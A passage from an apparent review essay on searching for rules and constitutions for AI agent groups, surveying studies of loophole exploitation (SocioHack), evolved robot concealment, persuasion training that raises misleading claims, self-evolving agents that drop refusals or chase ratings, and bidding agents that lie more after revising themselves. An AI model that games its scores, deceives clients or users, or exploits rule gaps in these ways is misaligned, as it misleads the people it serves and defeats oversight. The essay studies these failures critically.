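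Scoring a group by its worst-off agent can also fail. With this score, a simpler method, which changed only the prompt, sometimes produced a group in which every agent cleaned and none ate. Equality was a perfect 1.00, but each agent lost about 287 points.

The inspection is reassuring about the final set-ups, but one person did it, and nobody had asked the outer model to cheat, a test Gallego leaves to future work. The games used for scoring were "held-out" in that the inner model had not practised on them, but the outer search used them to decide which changes to keep, so they don't count as a held-out test here.

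### Regulations with their amendments removed

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studied exploits of written rules. Its benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are real regulations, on subjects such as insider trading, drug patents and bankruptcy, in which people found loopholes that later amendments closed. The researchers removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems are invented and contain planted loopholes. The last 20 put the same planted loopholes in imaginary worlds, such as a magical academy.

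One of the real cases is airline ticketing. The model plays a traveller who earns a point for each dollar saved and 50 points for reaching the right city. Training then runs in a loop:

1. The model reads the rules and the scoring, and writes six plans in ordinary language. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
2. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It translates each plan into actions from a fixed list that the first model never sees, works out the consequences and calculates a score.
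3. Reinforcement learning makes plans like the high-scoring ones more likely.
4. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system writes a patch that forbids it and adds the patch to the rules. Later plans that break a patch earn nothing.

After ten rounds, or 60 plans, Liu and colleagues compared the loopholes the model had found with the real amendments. They measured recall, the share of amendments whose loophole the model had found, and precision, the share of the model's strategies that matched some amendment. They gave three other methods, none of which used training, the same limit of 60 plans. Plain sampling wrote all the plans at once, repeated prompting showed the model the growing list of patches, and evolutionary prompting had a language model combine and alter the best plans.

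| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 91% |
| Plain sampling | 54% | 84% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53% | 79% |
| Repeated prompting | 43% | 79% |

Evolutionary prompting, the method most like a norm search, found no more than plain sampling did. Four other open models trained the same way reached 46% to 52% recall, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

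One plan could match several amendments, so a recall of 61% doesn't mean that the model discovered each one separately. In the airline case, a single plan matched nine of the ten amendments. It combined several well-known tricks, including hidden-city ticketing, where a traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a further city and gets off at the stopover. On average, the first strategy the trained model found in each system matched 44% of the amendments.

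The model had probably also read about many of these loopholes, since they are public. The planted loopholes are a better test of whether it can find something new. Reinforcement learning found 52% of them in both the realistic and the imaginary settings, so memory isn't the whole explanation. But it no longer led the other methods, since plain sampling found 44% in the realistic settings and 61% in the imaginary ones, and evolutionary prompting found 52% and 59%.

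### Checks on the judge and the simulator

Gemini 3 Flash also judged whether a strategy matched an amendment, so its errors could affect both the training and the results. Liu and colleagues had two people separately label 100 pairs of strategies and amendments without seeing the model's verdicts. The two agreed on only 83 pairs, so some matches are hard even for people to judge. A third person settled the other 17, and the model's verdicts agreed with the final labels on 93 of the 100 pairs.

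Human reviewers also checked how the simulator translated plans into actions, and accepted 89.8% of the translations as reasonable. That average includes plans for which the simulator recorded no action, which every reviewer accepted. Where it did record actions, both reviewers accepted the translation in 74% of cases.

A high score could also come from quirks of the simulator instead of gaps in the rules. To test this, the team showed the policy model pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would rate higher. The model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the strategies exploit gaps in the rules. The argument is weak, because training can favour a quirk that the model can't identify when asked, just as digital organisms exploited a test without understanding it. The match between the strategies and the amendments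 is better evidence, since legislators, courts and companies wrote the amendments for reasons unrelated to this simulator.

### What the repairs did

Liu and colleagues tried the simplest repair, raising the penalties, by multiplying every penalty in the scoring by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties mostly delayed the first loophole, and even at 20 times the original level the model found most of the historical loopholes. This would make sense if the penalties fall mainly on plans that get caught. For example, a higher fine for skipping flights doesn't affect a traveller whose airline never notices.

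The team also tested defences that changed the training, using three of the real regulations, where recall without any defence averaged 0.70. The best defence made the model's writing less random, which reduced the variety of plans it tried, and recall fell to 0.57. With the other defences, recall was between 0.63 and 0.73. The published recall for each regulation is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests that each regulation had ten amendments. If so, the best defence prevented about four discoveries out of 30, and a second run might well give a different number.

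Patching the rules limited how high exploits could score but did not stop new ones from appearing. When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five regulations, new loopholes kept accumulating to the end, with totals ranging from 12 for the salary cap in American basketball to 65 for airline tickets. Many patches banned particular wording or a visible result but left the underlying mechanism alone, so later plans used the same mechanism and still complied. As in digital evolution, a repair was often followed by another exploit. The limit on scores showed in three of the five cases, where the best score came within the first dozen or so rounds.

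The models' own judgement was a weak safeguard. When asked whether its strategies were exploitative, the model flagged 37% of the loopholes it had found. It did well when a plan raised obvious legal or ethical concerns, but badly when the loophole lay in a procedure or in how two institutions interact. The model often refused when told outright to hack the system, but almost never when told to score well under the same rules. A request to improve a constitution's score is the second kind of instruction, so a model that writes norms is unlikely to refuse it.

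Liu and colleagues tested only model-level defences, not formal checking of the rules, human review or monitoring after the rules take effect.

### Rules selected among obedient agents

These results suggest that norm search has a weakness that doesn't show up in its scores. Kumar and colleagues describe their rules as ones that agents "follow explicitly", and the agents cite the rules by name in their printed reasoning. A search among such agents compares what happens when everyone complies in good faith. Since no agent tries to abuse the rules, being hard to abuse doesn't improve a rule's score.

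The winning constitution has at least one gap of this kind. An agent on a square rich enough to announce under the sixth rule always has a higher-priority task, either depositing under the first rule or gathering under the third. It can therefore keep the square to itself, for instance to avoid being eliminated, and never announce anything without breaking any rule. The agents didn't apply the rules this way, and in one printed game they made three announcements about the same cluster of stone.

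Some models do read instructions this way when doing so serves a goal they were given. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B gave only one object in 318 of 480 trials. It had not misunderstood the request, since in a separate test it always recognised that such a user wanted more than one. Other models, including several trained for long reasoning, usually gave more than one. These are older models, but the differences between them suggest that a constitution could work in a group of agents running one model and fail in a group running another.

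These experiments do not show that agents living under an evolved constitution will look for gaps in it. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated because Gallego asked it to, the SocioHack models were trained on their scores, and Llama was told to keep what it could. Agents in the grid game had a motive to exploit the wording of their rules, because they faced elimination, but there is no sign that they did. The risk is greater if the rules obstruct agents' goals, or if a developer later trains agents on the results they achieve under those rules. Liu and colleagues warn specifically about such training.

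Existing tests don't settle the matter. Kumar and colleagues call their zero-sum rules an extreme case that doesn't represent realistic self-interest. The evolved constitution did not bind the hostile team that later killed all the agents under it, so the attack tested the group's defences rather than the wording of its rules. In Gallego's games, all the agents run the same program, and none can decide to stop cooperating.

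### Testing a rule before adopting it

The same search can also help the people who write the rules. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators train a model against a draft law and close the gaps it finds before anyone else does. The designer of a constitution could reward one agent for its own survival, as long as it breaks none of the finished rules, and read what it comes up with.

The high precision means that a reviewer would waste little time on false alarms, at least for rules like the real regulations. For drug patents, the model's patches also followed the order of actual reforms. The first matched a 2003 law, the next a 2013 court decision, and later ones matched bills that Congress had not passed by 2026. The model may have read about all of these during training, which weakens this as evidence of foresight.

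The main limitation is that the search misses many loopholes. A new norm is most like the systems with planted loopholes, where the four methods found between 44% and 61% of them. Searching for longer didn't reliably help. After 100 rounds, the model had still missed between 20% and 70% of the amendments in the five regulations. On airline tickets it matched seven of the ten, although one plan from the shorter run had matched nine. A designer who runs such a test and finds no loopholes has therefore learned only a little about whether the rule is sound. Liu and colleagues also want experts to check any loophole a model proposes before anyone acts on it.

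*Constitutional* rules can also be checked with fewer resources, and without a simulator, by reading them clause by clause, as *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) does with the written policies that AI agents have to follow in benchmarks. The reviewer asks whether each clause covers the situation at hand, deals with borderline cases, fits with the other clauses, and relies on something unstated. Checking whether the clauses fit together would expose the conflict between gathering and announcing in the grid-world constitution. Checking for unstated assumptions would expose the fault in "Contribute 10 tokens every round", the evolved rule that Niranjani and colleagues tested at other multipliers, because the rule assumes that contributing makes the group richer.

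## Evidence on whether selection produces deception

Reading a constitution clause by clause can reveal a badly worded rule, but it can't show whether the agents governed by it tell each other the truth. For example, the rule "Tell the others where you found wood" has the same wording whether agents report real trees or invented ones.

Researchers use the word "deception" for several things, and evidence of one may be only weak evidence of another. Agents may mislead one another, as when a trader lies about what it needs. A candidate may behave differently when tested. Or a rule's wording may misdescribe its effect, as a "fair trading" rule would if it made agents accept unfair trades.

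Most of the evidence concerns agents that mislead others, and comes from signalling robots, models that compete for customers and agents that bid for contracts. The clearest case of selection producing behaviour that changes under test is still Ofria's organisms, which stopped copying themselves in the test environment. The evidence on misleading wording is more limited, and comes from comparing the wording of evolved rules and procedures with what they do.

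As with Ofria's organisms, none of this requires intent. Selection favours misleading behaviour whenever it scores higher, whatever the reason for it.

### Robots that learned to hide food

The story about robots with blue lights in Lehman and colleagues' collection comes from a series of experiments in Switzerland. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put groups of ten simulated robots in a square arena three metres wide for a minute at a time. A robot gained a point for each twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost a point for each one it spent at the poison, which looked the same from a distance. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot whose light attracted others risked losing its place.

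Each group had ten robots, either all identical or all unrelated. The search kept either the 20% of robots with the best individual scores or robots from the 20% of groups with the best average scores. The team ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations, with 100 groups per generation. In control runs, the team disabled the lights.

In three of the combinations, groups with lights did better than groups without them, because the robots evolved useful signals. But when the search selected unrelated robots by their individual scores, groups with lights did worse than groups without them. These robots tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of the 20 runs they still drove towards blue light.

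Identical robots selected by group score evolved two forms of honest signalling. In 12 of the 20 runs they used light to mark the food, and in the other eight they used it to mark the poison. Marking the food scored higher on average (about 260 against 197), but no run switched systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would have broken the system, so an honest convention can also be a local optimum.

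Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed the competitive case more closely. At first the robots flashed at random. As they learned to stay at the food, more of the flashing came from there, so blue light became a useful clue although no robot had evolved to signal. The team measured how useful it was with

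I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4, where H = −Σ p_q ln p_q

Here p_q is the share of time that the food lies in the quarter of a robot's view with the q-th most blue light. The index I is 0 if blue light gives no information about the food's direction and 1 if it always indicates the direction perfectly. If the food lies in the quarter with the most blue light half the time, and in each of the other three a sixth of the time, I is about 0.10.

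The index reached 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell, because robots that stayed dark near the food faced less crowding. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison, but they never stopped lighting up near the food entirely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up there, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that robots followed blue light less as it became less informative, so lighting up near the food hurt a robot less and selection against it weakened.

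According to Lehman and colleagues, rival robots evolved to show blue at the poison. The 2009 measurements suggest that much of the change was concealment, since the robots reduced their light most at the food. Anyone who tries to detect deception by looking for false messages would miss this concealment, because a robot that stays dark sends no message.

In a later experiment, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010), selection favoured more honest signals among more closely related robots. The team evolved robots in groups of eight, with 30 populations at each of five levels of relatedness, and always selected them by their individual scores. Relatedness correlated with how reliably the robots' lights indicated the food (0.58) and with how well the robots performed (0.64). When the team made the robots blind to blue light, relatedness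 no longer had a significant effect on performance, so the signals probably caused that effect.

How often the robots signalled was a poor guide to how reliable their signals were. Kumar and colleagues counted their agents' messages and gifts, but such counts can't show whether the messages were true.

The norm search resembles the honest conditions in one respect. All the agents share a constitution, and the search selects constitutions by the group's score, so a rule that makes members mislead one another in ways that lower that score should be eliminated. The Overseer gives individual agents a reason to lie, but surviving agents leave no offspring, so their survival doesn't select for lying. Successfully lying to outsiders, however, can raise a constitution's score if the score depends on beating a rival team, persuading customers or satisfying an evaluator.

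### Models selected by an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied that situation with language models competing for an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. In the simpler of two training methods, the model then learned to imitate the message most of them preferred.

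El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task. The gain in the table is how far a trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%. Another language model, GPT-4o, flagged messages that misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain (percentage points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
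| Sales | Llama | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 2.4 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.2 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 5.4 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.8 | 7.78% | 6.64% |

The other method also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each message. It produced the largest increase, from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's social media posts (about 17 posts to 49). El and Zou's abstract gives this as a 188.6% rise, alongside a gain of 7.5 points. Some other pairs of figures in the abstract come from different training runs. For example, it lists a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% for the model that gained 6.3 points in sales.

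The flagged statements can't explain most of the gains. Llama's sales pitches won 6.3 percentage points more often, while the share with a flagged claim rose by 0.13 points. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a loss into a win, those pitches would account for only a fiftieth of the improvement. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the falsehoods, the audience was mainly responding to something else, such as a livelier style. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half, while its sales hardly changed.

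In one case of selection by an audience, Llama's social media posts won more often after training and contained less disinformation. Disinformation fell more with the other training method, to 5.53%.

The results also depend on the simulated audience. El and Zou first gave the simulated people short biographies, then repeated the experiment with people described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Training still made the messages more persuasive. But election disinformation did not change on average, and social media disinformation rose in only one of the four trained models. Misrepresentation in sales rose in all four, by 6% to 47%.

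El and Zou also showed real people pairs of pitches from Llama. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This closely matches the simulation, so the gain in persuasion carried over to people, but it doesn't show that the falsehoods helped. Participants judged which description would make them more likely to buy, and nobody received a product that didn't match its description. Real buyers can look things up, return goods and remember who misled them, and El and Zou note that such checks might reduce the problem.

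### Agents that revise themselves

Self-evolving agents change their own instructions, memory, tools or underlying model as they work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether these agents become less safe as they change. Much of what they found is a loss of caution, such as obeying harmful requests that the agent used to refuse, but two of their experiments come closer to deception.

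In one study, models handled 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance after reading records of earlier cases and how well each had gone. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often copied whatever had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. When a user had been shot, one medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Without the records, no model did anything unsafe in these cases. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the rate of unsafe behavior partly reflects how suggestive the records were.

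In a longer simulation, however, the agent built up its own memory. It behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it was treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Telling the models to use their memories only as references reduced unsafe responses from 72% to 51% of cases.

The other experiment is relevant to misleading wording. Shao and colleagues used an automated search to improve the procedure by which a system writes code. The winning procedure generated three solutions independently and combined them, which looks harmless. Yet the system's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36% to 6%. The combining step favoured detailed solutions, and a detailed answer to a harmful request can do more damage than a sketchy one. The description of the procedure was accurate, but a reviewer who relied on it would have missed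 the drop in refusals.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, make the stronger claim that competition between self-evolving agents reliably leads to deception. In 50 scenarios, agents bid for a client's contract. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, while the client saw only what the bidders said. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. GPT-4o played the client. It also counted the false claims, and for that task it had access to the private profiles.

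When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions before any revision and in 90–98% afterwards. The share of turns containing false claims rose from 36–64% to 48–78%, and win rates rose from at most 10% to 20–48%. The experiment therefore shows an existing habit of lying growing stronger, but provides little evidence about how one might arise among honest agents.

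Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that no rare alternative could displace it. They allowed only one round of revision, which can't establish this. It is also unclear how much the lies contributed to winning. Before any revision, giving agents permission to deceive made every model lie on more of its turns but hardly changed how often it won.

The study also doesn't show how honest bidders would fare. Agents told to evolve towards honesty did well, and Gemini won every contract, but under that instruction Gemini and Kimi averaged more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents free to evolve in any direction. The client couldn't check any claims, so honesty had little chance of helping a bidder win.

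Competing language models also lie without selection. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had agents build up industry and armies in a shared natural environment, and let them announce their next attack. Some announcements were false even when the agents had no permission to lie. Permission mainly increased bluffing and misdirection, and agents lied less when they could see the state of the environment.

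If models tend to write dishonest strategies from the start, lying may increase over the generations even if it brings no advantage. A study can separate this tendency from the effect of selection by adding a neutral condition, in which strategies pass from one generation to the next without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds one for this reason. El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones, so they can't rule out that a model would have become less accurate by imitating any of its own messages, preferred or not.

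*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* also describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the better-scoring half of a group survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o. The same selection rule led to opposite results, though these are old models and cooperation isn't the same as honesty.

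### An evolved rule against deceptive trades

One evolved constitution addresses deception directly. In the trading game that Niranjani and colleagues used, the top-priority rule is called "NoDeceptiveProposals", and it forbids a trader to offer more of a resource than it holds. This might look like evidence that selection can discover honesty. But the score already penalised such offers. For this game, the conflict term is

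C = (offers of goods the trader lacks + rejected offers) / all offers

The prompt for the rule-writing model included an explanation of how the score worked, and the stated purpose in the rule's own summary is to reduce conflict. As with the ban on attacks in the grid-world, the designers had built that aim into the scoring formula.

The rule also forbids traders from offering grain they don't have, but this lie gains them nothing because a trade fails if either side can't deliver. A trader might gain more by exaggerating its needs, hiding a surplus or telling a rival that nobody has any cloth. The score didn't depend on whether the traders' compulsory broadcasts about their needs and surpluses were true.

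It isn't clear that the rule reduced the offers it bans. The paper reports zero conflict in every trading game, but its scores are too low for that to be true. The published productivity and scores imply an average conflict (C) of about 0.14 with no constitution, 0.12 with the evolved one and 0.05 with voted rules. The difference between 0.14 and 0.12 could easily be chance, and the figures don't separate undeliverable offers from rejections. The groups with voted rules had the least conflict, although the one voted trading constitution the paper prints has no rule against undeliverable offers.

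Another rule in the evolved constitution, "AcceptFairTrades", requires a trader to accept any offer of something it needs if it has enough of what the other side wants. The rule has no test of fairness. A trader that needs one unit of cloth and holds 12 units of grain should accept an offer of the cloth for all 12. A further rule allows a trader to reject an offer only when unable to meet it. Both rules suit a score that penalises rejections, and a greedy trader could exploit them.

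The name therefore misdescribes the effect, but this isn't good evidence that selection caused the mismatch. The constitution had no clear advantage in score, and the model may have just chosen a pleasant name. Even without any search, voting agents wrote misleading rules that promised "automatic" adjustments no program carried out.

### Whether a norm search has produced a deceptive norm

None of the evolved constitutions published by Kumar and colleagues or Niranjani and colleagues tells agents to mislead anyone. That is weak evidence of honesty, because agents can mislead others without a rule telling them to, and neither team checked messages against the facts. In the original grid-world, agents under the winning rules sent almost no messages, so there was little to check. But in the trading and public goods games, the evolved rules call for every player to broadcast in every round, for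 up to 180 broadcasts per game.

At least a few of those broadcasts were probably false. In the public goods game where players held back some of their tokens, the constitution still required each of them to announce a full contribution every round, so if they complied, some of the announcements were untrue. The group's score was lower than usual, so selection would have worked against this behaviour. Nobody would have noticed a lie that raised the score, unless it was an offer the player couldn't fulfil.

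These searches also could not detect a norm that works differently outside a test. Changing the multiplier can reveal a brittle rule, but neither team kept the game the same while varying the signs that a test was under way, so a constitution whose agents behaved well only under observation would have scored the same as one whose agents always behaved well.

Some of the missing checks might be possible without running new games. Niranjani and colleagues logged every agent's actions, and the trading program had data on what each trader held and needed. If the logs include the text of the broadcasts, anyone with access to the logs could count the false broadcasts and check whether the traders who sent them did better.

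## Rules found in simulation and then tried on people

The evolved constitutions described so far governed only language-model agents in games. In four other projects, researchers used simulated players to search for a rule, then had real people play under it for money. This is the strongest check so far on whether searched rules work outside the simulator. The projects used reinforcement learning instead of evolution, and their rules divide money, set taxes or suggest partners, but the searches have the same inner and outer loops as a norm search.

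### A rule that had to win votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used an investment game for four players. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three all receive the same amount as one another, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. Each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule determines how much each player gets back.

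Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the three other players have 4 each and put in all of them. The fund holds 17 coins and grows to 27.2. An equal split gives everyone 6.8. A "libertarian" rule returns each player's own contribution plus 60%, which is 8 for the richer player and 6.4 for each of the others. A "liberal egalitarian" rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they put in, so the richer player gets 3.9 and the others get 7.8 each.

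To search for a better rule, the team trained neural networks on about 4,000 records from pilot games to imitate people. These virtual players chose how much to contribute and voted between rules, favouring the one that paid them more relative to their starting coins, because this best predicted real votes. Another network then learned to divide the fund to win votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest hand-made rule in a simulated tournament. The team tested the results on people, added the new data and repeated the process.

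In the main test, new participants played ten rounds under each of two rules, then voted on which to use in a final paid block. The searched rule won 66.2% of 776 votes against the equal split, 60.8% of 740 against the libertarian rule, and 54.5% of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian rule. (The paper reports 2,508 participants, which seems to leave out the first comparison.) In the most unequal groups, the searched rule won 47.4% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a statistical tie.

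The winning rule pays players according to the share of their coins they give, but returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half. It uses only information from the current round, because the researchers gave the network no memory, partly so that they could explain what it did.

In a further experiment, the team repeated the search with virtual players that maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. In unequal groups, the resulting rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who hold three of the four votes. But with real people, the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Of 736 participants, 421 (57%) preferred the rule trained on human data. In groups where everyone started with 10 coins, the two rules tied. Since the two searches differed only in their simulated players, the result in unequal groups is good evidence that a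 fault in the simulator can produce a worse rule.

Koster and colleagues also compared the rule found by search with human judgement. They trained 61 former players for about an hour as referees to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new participants, 62.4% preferred the searched rule to the referees' divisions. The referees' decisions depended less on what players had contributed, and gave poorer players too little credit for contributing a large share of a small endowment. The referees had far less practice than the network, which had trained on about ten million simulated games.

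Voting bases the score on people's preferences, but a majority can still vote to exploit a minority. Koster and colleagues warn of this and suggest adding protections for minorities to the score.

### Sharing a common resource

In a second project, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) judged rules by the total amount that players took home instead of by votes. Four players share a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, a rule allocates units to the players, who keep some and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but a pool that reaches zero never recovers.

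The first experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each rule. When the rule shared the pool equally, people returned too little and the pool usually collapsed. When the rule allocated units in proportion to what players had just returned, anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part. The rule found by search produced about 150% more for the players than the proportional rule, with much less inequality (a Gini coefficient just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4, where 0 means perfect equality). It typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer.

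The preprint, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, describes how the team turned this behaviour into a formula. With R units in the pool, player i receives

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (i's last return / everyone's last returns), where w = (R/200)²²

The first term gives every player an equal share, and the second gives each player a share proportional to what they returned. With 150 units in the pool, w is about 0.002, so the second term determines almost all of the allocation. At 190 units, w is 0.32, and when the pool is full, everyone gets the same amount.

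In the next experiment, people earned about as much under this formula as under the neural network, with less inequality. The virtual players had predicted the formula's success, although their training data included no games played under it. The team then retrained the network with data from 453 more groups. In a test with 80 groups per rule, participants earned slightly more under the new version than under the formula, but they clearly preferred the formula. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. The score measured only money, so the search did not select for rules that people liked.

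A last experiment tested whether people would learn to beat the retrained network. Groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the network and fell under the proportional rule. This is reassuring, but three games give people little time to find an exploit.

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern for a rule about who interacts with whom. Sixteen players sit on a network, and each can pay 0.05 per neighbour to give every neighbour 0.1. A program suggests links to add or cut, and players may refuse. The team trained the program on simple bots fitted to human data and tested it on 208 new people. After 15 rounds, 77.7% cooperated, compared with 42.8% in fixed networks and 61.2% under an earlier hand-made method that separated cooperators from free-riders.

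The trained program instead moved free-riders into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators. A simple hand-written copy, based on players' last choices and the round number, worked as well with 224 further participants. Under the trained program, free-riders never earned less on average than cooperators, so the program's success depended on something other than immediate profit, perhaps fairness or conformity. AI agents trained only to maximise their earnings might respond differently.

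### Taxes and simulated workers

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) searched for tax rates. In the inner loop, simulated workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. They learn to maximise the value of their income after tax, minus the effort of earning it. In the outer loop, a planner sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of every tax year, and the program divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner's score is equality multiplied by productivity. In simulation, the planner's taxes scored 16% higher than those set by the Saez formula, a standard method from economics.

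The high earners learned to lower their total tax by alternating between years of high and low income. This works when higher brackets have lower rates. For example, if tax is 50% on the first 100 coins and 20% above that, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while a worker who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 70. According to the 2022 journal version of *The AI Economist*, workers did this under the searched taxes and the Saez formula, but not under American federal rates, which rise with income.

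Unlike the obedient agents in the constitution experiments, these workers had their own goals and looked for ways around the rules while the search was running. The planner's score therefore included the losses from tax avoidance. But the search did not penalize avoidance itself, and it kept taxes that allowed it because the overall result was still better.

The 2020 paper also reports a trial on Amazon's crowdworking platform, with batches of 58 and 57 participants. Groups of four played five-minute games under four tax systems, for $5 plus a bonus of up to $10. The taxes found by search followed a single fixed schedule, while the planner in the simulation could change rates every year. The team removed trading because people found it too hard to use, and divided the income brackets by three because people earned less than the simulated workers.

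The 16% lead over the Saez formula did not carry over to human players. On equality times productivity, the searched schedule did about as well as the Saez and federal taxes, and significantly better only than no tax. It beat all three on a second measure, which gives more weight to poorer players' welfare. Zheng and colleagues report each measure for a different batch, so neither result has a direct replication. They also dropped 14 of 125 games for very low output, mainly to exclude players with connection problems. A tax that discouraged work would also lower output, so this filter could hide some of the harm.

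Part of the advantage may have disappeared without trading, because trade had helped spread income in the simulation. Real players also blocked each other from resources and trapped each other in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

Even a successful trial of this kind would not show that a policy is acceptable. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review co-written by a member of the AI Economist team, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out that the original rates exceeded 50% at every income and reached 80% for lower earners. Few governments would consider such rates, but the score did not rule them out.

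### Simulating people with language models

Language models make it easier to simulate a population, since researchers can describe each person in a prompt instead of recording thousands of games. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) built a tax simulation with up to 100 workers, all played by one small Llama model. Each worker has a short biography and a skill level based on American census data. One entrepreneur's biography says that higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success".

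A planner, also a language model, found taxes that raised welfare 93% above its level under current federal rates. A simple grid search raised it 114%. But in this version of the simulation, welfare depends partly on whether the language model judges each worker to be satisfied, and dissatisfaction can halve a worker's utility. Much of the gain may therefore come from taxes that suit the workers' biographies. Karten and colleagues compare their results with economic formulas and do not report a trial with people.

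Critics argue that such populations need much better checks. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis", citing a review by Larooij and Törnberg. Many researchers ask people whether the simulated behaviour looks plausible, or compare overall statistics, but neither test shows that a model reproduces what individuals do. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) adds that models tend to give the most probable answer and so understate how much people differ. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that matching human averages is not enough evidence, and that researchers should also examine the mechanisms behind the results.

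For a search over rules, it matters most that simulated people react to a change of rule as real people do. A simulated population can match human contributions in one game and still react differently when the rules change. The models that Teo tested reacted to the option to punish in the opposite way from people, so a search using them would tend to discard punishment rules that work well with people. Newer models may do better, but someone would have to measure this for each model and type of rule.

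### What helped, and what paid games leave open

The Democratic AI experiments provide the best evidence that human data helps, at least when players start out unequal. But it isn't always necessary. Tacchetti and colleagues describe another redistribution rule that worked with people after training only with simulated players that adapted to it. They also point out that designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but people may behave differently under the new rule than in the games used to build the model. One answer is to alternate between human play and retraining. In one project, about seven rounds of this turned a random rule into one more popular than strong hand-made rules.

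In both the common-pool and network projects, researchers studied what the search had found and wrote a short rule that worked about as well. Hjelmblom had also used evolved norms as a source of ideas for a human editor. A short rule is less likely to depend on quirks of the simulated players, and the people it governs can understand it.

Testing a rule on fresh participants makes it possible to tell whether it works. The AI Economist trial is weaker than the others in this respect. Zheng and colleagues chose one schedule from several good candidates and mention that more random planners had transferred less well, which suggests that earlier results with people may have influenced the choice.

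These successes come from a narrow range of conditions. Strangers played online for a few dollars or pounds, usually for under an hour. They mostly made one decision each round, and could not form a party, hire a lawyer or move elsewhere. Participants in the Democratic AI study didn't know whether a person or a program was dividing the fund, so their votes don't show whether people would trust an AI-designed rule. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that these rules are not guaranteed to withstand players who try to disrupt them, or who change their behaviour because they know a program is learning from it. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) treats it as an open question whether such rules can sustain cooperation when exchanges are local and overlapping.

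Three of the four projects also came from overlapping teams at Google DeepMind. We don't know how many other rules found by search failed with people and were never published.

### Constitutions for AI agents

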